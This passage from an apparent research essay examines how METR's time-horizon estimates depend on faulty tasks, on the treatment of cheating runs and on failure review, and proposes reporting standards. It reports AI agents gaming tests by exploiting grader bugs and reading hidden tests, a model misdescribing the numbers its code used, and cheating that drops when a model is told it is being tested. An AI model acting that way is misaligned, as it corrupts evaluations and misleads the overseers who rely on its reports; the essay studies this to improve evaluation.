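METR considered the effect of the seven tasks small compared with its confidence interval, which extends a factor of about 2.2 either side of the original estimate. Removing the tasks multiplies the estimate by 1.28, which on a logarithmic scale is about a third of the way to the upper end of the interval. Counting the cheating runs as successes moves the estimate about two-fifths of the way, and doing both moves it 86% of the way.

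However, METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its data, so it mainly shows how much the result depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. It doesn't measure how far faulty tasks that make agents fail push the estimate down. A larger suite with the same share of faulty tasks would have a narrower interval and the same error. With both changes, the interval's upper end roughly tripled, while the estimate only doubled. The upper end matters more to an evaluator who wants to rule out dangerous capabilities.

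METR makes a similar choice when it measures how long tasks take people. It uses only successful attempts, in effect treating failures as spurious, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, according to the same METR post. An alternative is to treat a failed four-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than four hours. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, at least as much as when METR removed the seven faulty tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any individual horizon.

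An adjustment can also leave comparisons between models largely unchanged. Removing the seven tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28% too, so METR concluded that it hadn't underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relative to GPT-5. But both models come from the same developer, and the faults might affect another company's model differently.

METR's conclusion that the risk was low depended on a forecast as well as the current horizon. The forecast's worst case was that OpenAI's models would reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR argued that even 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. If the forecast had risen in proportion to the current estimate, removing the faulty tasks would have raised the worst case to about 17 hours. Also counting the cheating runs as successes would have raised it to about 26 hours, above the 20 hours that METR had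 argued was safe.

This is a rough calculation, and METR didn't publish a forecast with these adjustments. It called even the 5-hour-15-minute estimate "far from concerning", partly because agents usually do worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks. Still, an adjustment small enough to fall within today's interval can remove much of a forecast's safety margin.

The faulty tasks also limited how long a horizon the suite could measure. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent. It was about 10 hours with all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty ones, a rise of 56%. Both figures are too high for any real agent, because they use the luckiest result on each task and may include cheating. But the rise was twice that for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which fits the benchmark audits, where faults accounted for more of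 a stronger agent's failures.

### Why reviewing only failures is biased

METR's warning about reviewing only failed runs applied to its own search for faulty tasks. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs, and the grader is wrong about five of the passes and five of the failures. The errors cancel out, so the 50% score is correct. If reviewers examine only the failures and correct all five errors there, the score rises to 55%. Reading the failures more carefully doesn't help, because the remaining errors are all among the passes.

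METR looked for cheating, but an agent can also succeed spuriously by making a lucky guess, remembering a solution from its training data, or passing a test that is too lenient. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found the answers to security puzzles in blog posts, opened a benchmark's dataset on the web, or reproduced a figure by reading a text file instead of running the scripts. A monitor that looks for tampering with the grader could miss most of these cases.

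A success can be genuine even if the work is poor. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench. Many of those solutions may fix the problem, but in code that is hard to read or maintain. A customer might care about code quality more than an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can fix bugs at all.

METR's elicitation guidelines require specific evidence before an evaluator excludes a high-scoring task because the model has memorised it. Such evidence could be that the model quotes an existing solution at length, or writes a working program in one go when the task normally takes repeated debugging. This caution suits a safety test because wrongly excluding a success makes the model look less capable than it is. An evaluator who wants an accurate estimate rather than an upper limit should require equally good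 evidence before reclassifying a failure.

Reviewers can also introduce errors by "correcting" a grader that was right. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5.2 in which graders correctly marked some runs as cheating. The numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it claimed to have used, in ways that materially changed the solution. Judging only by what the model wrote, the graders had seemed to have bugs. The research took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows why reviewers need to compare an agent's description of its work with the work itself.

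A fairer review would draw a random sample from all the runs and hide the grader's verdict. Reviewers would decide whether the agent had done the task as intended, and the evaluator would compare their decisions with the grader's to find both runs wrongly passed and runs wrongly failed. In their airline audit, Kirgis and colleagues withheld the verdict from the models that judged the runs, although the audit concentrated on failures. Hiding the verdict won't always work, because a transcript may include test results that reveal it.

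### When cheating decides the result

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. How METR treated the cheating runs changed the estimated horizon far more than it had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

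| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

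The estimate becomes so uncertain because a strong model completes most of the short tasks, and only the longer ones show where its success rate starts to fall. Without them, the fitted curve has to extend far beyond the remaining data. For example, if an agent succeeds at 95% of one-hour tasks and the longest remaining tasks take eight hours, the horizon depends heavily on the success rate at eight hours.

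| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 50 hours |
| 85% | About 160 hours |
| 90% | About 3,600 hours |

These figures come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to the two success rates. A difference of ten percentage points at eight hours could result from just a few runs, yet it changes the horizon by a factor of about 70. Even a few usable results on 30-hour tasks would rule out many of these curves.

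METR had little data on long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, which gives 30 runs at the usual six per task. If a model cheats in all six runs of one such task, discarding them removes a fifth of the runs at that length.

Discarding also assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly about as often in the discarded runs as in others of similar length. This overestimates the model if it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, and underestimates it if it cheats whenever a shortcut is easier. The transcript may offer some evidence, since an agent that tries several honest approaches before exploiting a bug probably had more trouble with the task than one that goes straight for the bug. But the evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again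 to find out what either agent could do honestly.

A different prompt might also help. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can influence how often models cheat. When peralice added one sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the model's cheating rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

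If adding a single sentence stops a model from cheating and it then completes the task, its disqualified runs resemble spurious failures. Its behaviour with the added sentence is weaker evidence of how often it would cheat in ordinary use, when nobody tells it that it is being tested.

Newer models may cheat less. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test used difficult or impossible tasks, which is when an agent has most reason to cheat. But it measured a different behaviour from the one that affected METR's results, and GPT-6 Astra might behave differently in other settings.

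Less cheating wouldn't solve the shortage of hard tasks. Earlier in June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. Based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, it still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

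METR also reported that Mythos 5, among other weaknesses, occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions in difficult tasks and focused on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. Before treating these failures as evidence of a limit, an evaluator would have to check whether the instructions were clear and whether a general reminder would have helped. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were highlighting the difficulty of testing such models in the title of METR's update, which included the phrase "getting harder to measure".

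### Reporting failures as evidence of inability

If an evaluator concludes from failed runs that a model can't do something, readers need to know why those runs failed and how the evaluator treated them. Under METR's guidelines, a third-party reviewer should read the transcripts from the final test and confirm that every run counted as a failure has a summary of what happened and why.

The reviewer also checks that the remaining failures are capability or tradeoff failures, and that the evaluator made a reasonable effort to fix such problems on practice tasks. A failure is acceptable if one of the following is true:

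- It didn't appear on the practice tasks.
- It is a capability failure that the evaluator tried to fix without success.
- It is a tradeoff failure that the evaluator fixed on the practice tasks, but the fix didn't carry over to the test.
- It remained after the evaluator had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure.

Read literally, the rules require either the right type of failure or one of these four conditions, so an evaluator could label a failure "capability" without trying to fix anything. The rules make more sense if they require both.

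The table uses METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to show how much a public report can contain and what it may still leave out.

| What readers need | What METR reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|
| Causes of failure | It read "many" failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, but gave no count of the failures it considered genuine |
| Rule for changing scores | It rescored runs with unambiguous cheating that had made the attempt look successful |
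| Reviewer agreement | Not reported |
| Raw and adjusted results | Horizons for all four combinations, with full intervals for two |
| Unresolved cases | It expected further spurious failures, whose removal would raise the horizon somewhat |
| Safety margin | A worst-case forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes, compared with 20 hours that it considered still safe |

Explaining every failure takes a long time. A time-horizon evaluation has about 1,000 runs, so if 400 of them fail and each takes half an hour to review, one reviewer needs 200 hours. METR's whole evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took about two weeks. Two days before METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report, it learned that a bug might have affected the model and that it should ideally repeat its tests. This may be why it reviewed failures from an earlier version.

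A random sample is a reasonable substitute when time is short, as long as the report states the sample size. If reviewers find no spurious failures in a random sample of 60, the true share could still be about 5%. Since a few long tasks can determine the time horizon, it makes sense to review every failure on those and sample the rest.

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of review. The first is to decide what the analysis is for. An evaluator looking for rare dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, should avoid missing any, because people can easily check a few false alarms. An evaluator estimating how much a fault lowers the score has to limit both missed cases and false alarms.

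The second principle is to confirm that the transcripts contain the information the analysis needs, such as all the instructions and restrictions the agent received. A report should therefore state which records were missing or incomplete and how many runs this affected.

The third principle is to check the labels against human judgements, preferably on transcripts that the evaluators didn't use to develop their criteria. If a report claims that an agent can't do a task, it should state how well reviewers agreed on whether the agent's failures were spurious. Agreement on whether the agent succeeded, or on which step went wrong, isn't a substitute.

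The fourth principle is to measure how the labels relate to success. Evaluators should compare how often a problem occurs in successful and failed runs. They can then calculate a risk ratio, which is the success rate of runs with the problem divided by the success rate of runs without it. If 30% of runs with a tool error succeed and 60% of runs without one do, the ratio is 0.5. Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding from this ratio alone that the errors halved the success rate, because harder tasks may cause both more errors and more failures.

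Evaluators should also decide which runs to exclude, rerun or rescore before they see how each choice affects the result. METR's guidelines list signs that results may need checking, which evaluators can use without reading every transcript. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts at the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the agent may sometimes be crashing. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, while success on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass. When a check leads to a change, the report should give the results from before and after the change.

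Some failures will remain unexplained, and the report should count them separately. It should also state what wasn't tested. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, said it couldn't judge model B4 on the tasks the model hadn't attempted. Without such a statement, readers may assume the model lacks abilities that weren't tested.

Readers also have to trust the evaluator unless someone else can inspect the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs by default, with restricted access where necessary. They also propose a public register of known faults in each benchmark. Developers may object that transcripts could reveal trade secrets or private data, or leak test answers into future training data. Removing sensitive details and giving access only to independent reviewers would reduce these risks.

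METR's work shows why outside access matters. It evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under confidentiality agreements that required OpenAI to approve its reports. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but cautions readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

Developers could include a summary of failures in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for its evaluations of biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI could report the causes of failure and the effect of any adjustments beside each result it uses to argue that a model is below a threshold.

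METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team later tries to get better results from the model, and someone compares the forecast with what later models achieve.

A later estimate provides a rough check of METR's forecast for OpenAI's models. The forecast's worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. In June, METR estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol using its standard method, which counts cheating runs as failures. The forecast seems to have held, although METR had by then switched to a larger set of tasks. Discarding the cheating runs would have raised the estimate to 71 hours, more than five times the worst case.
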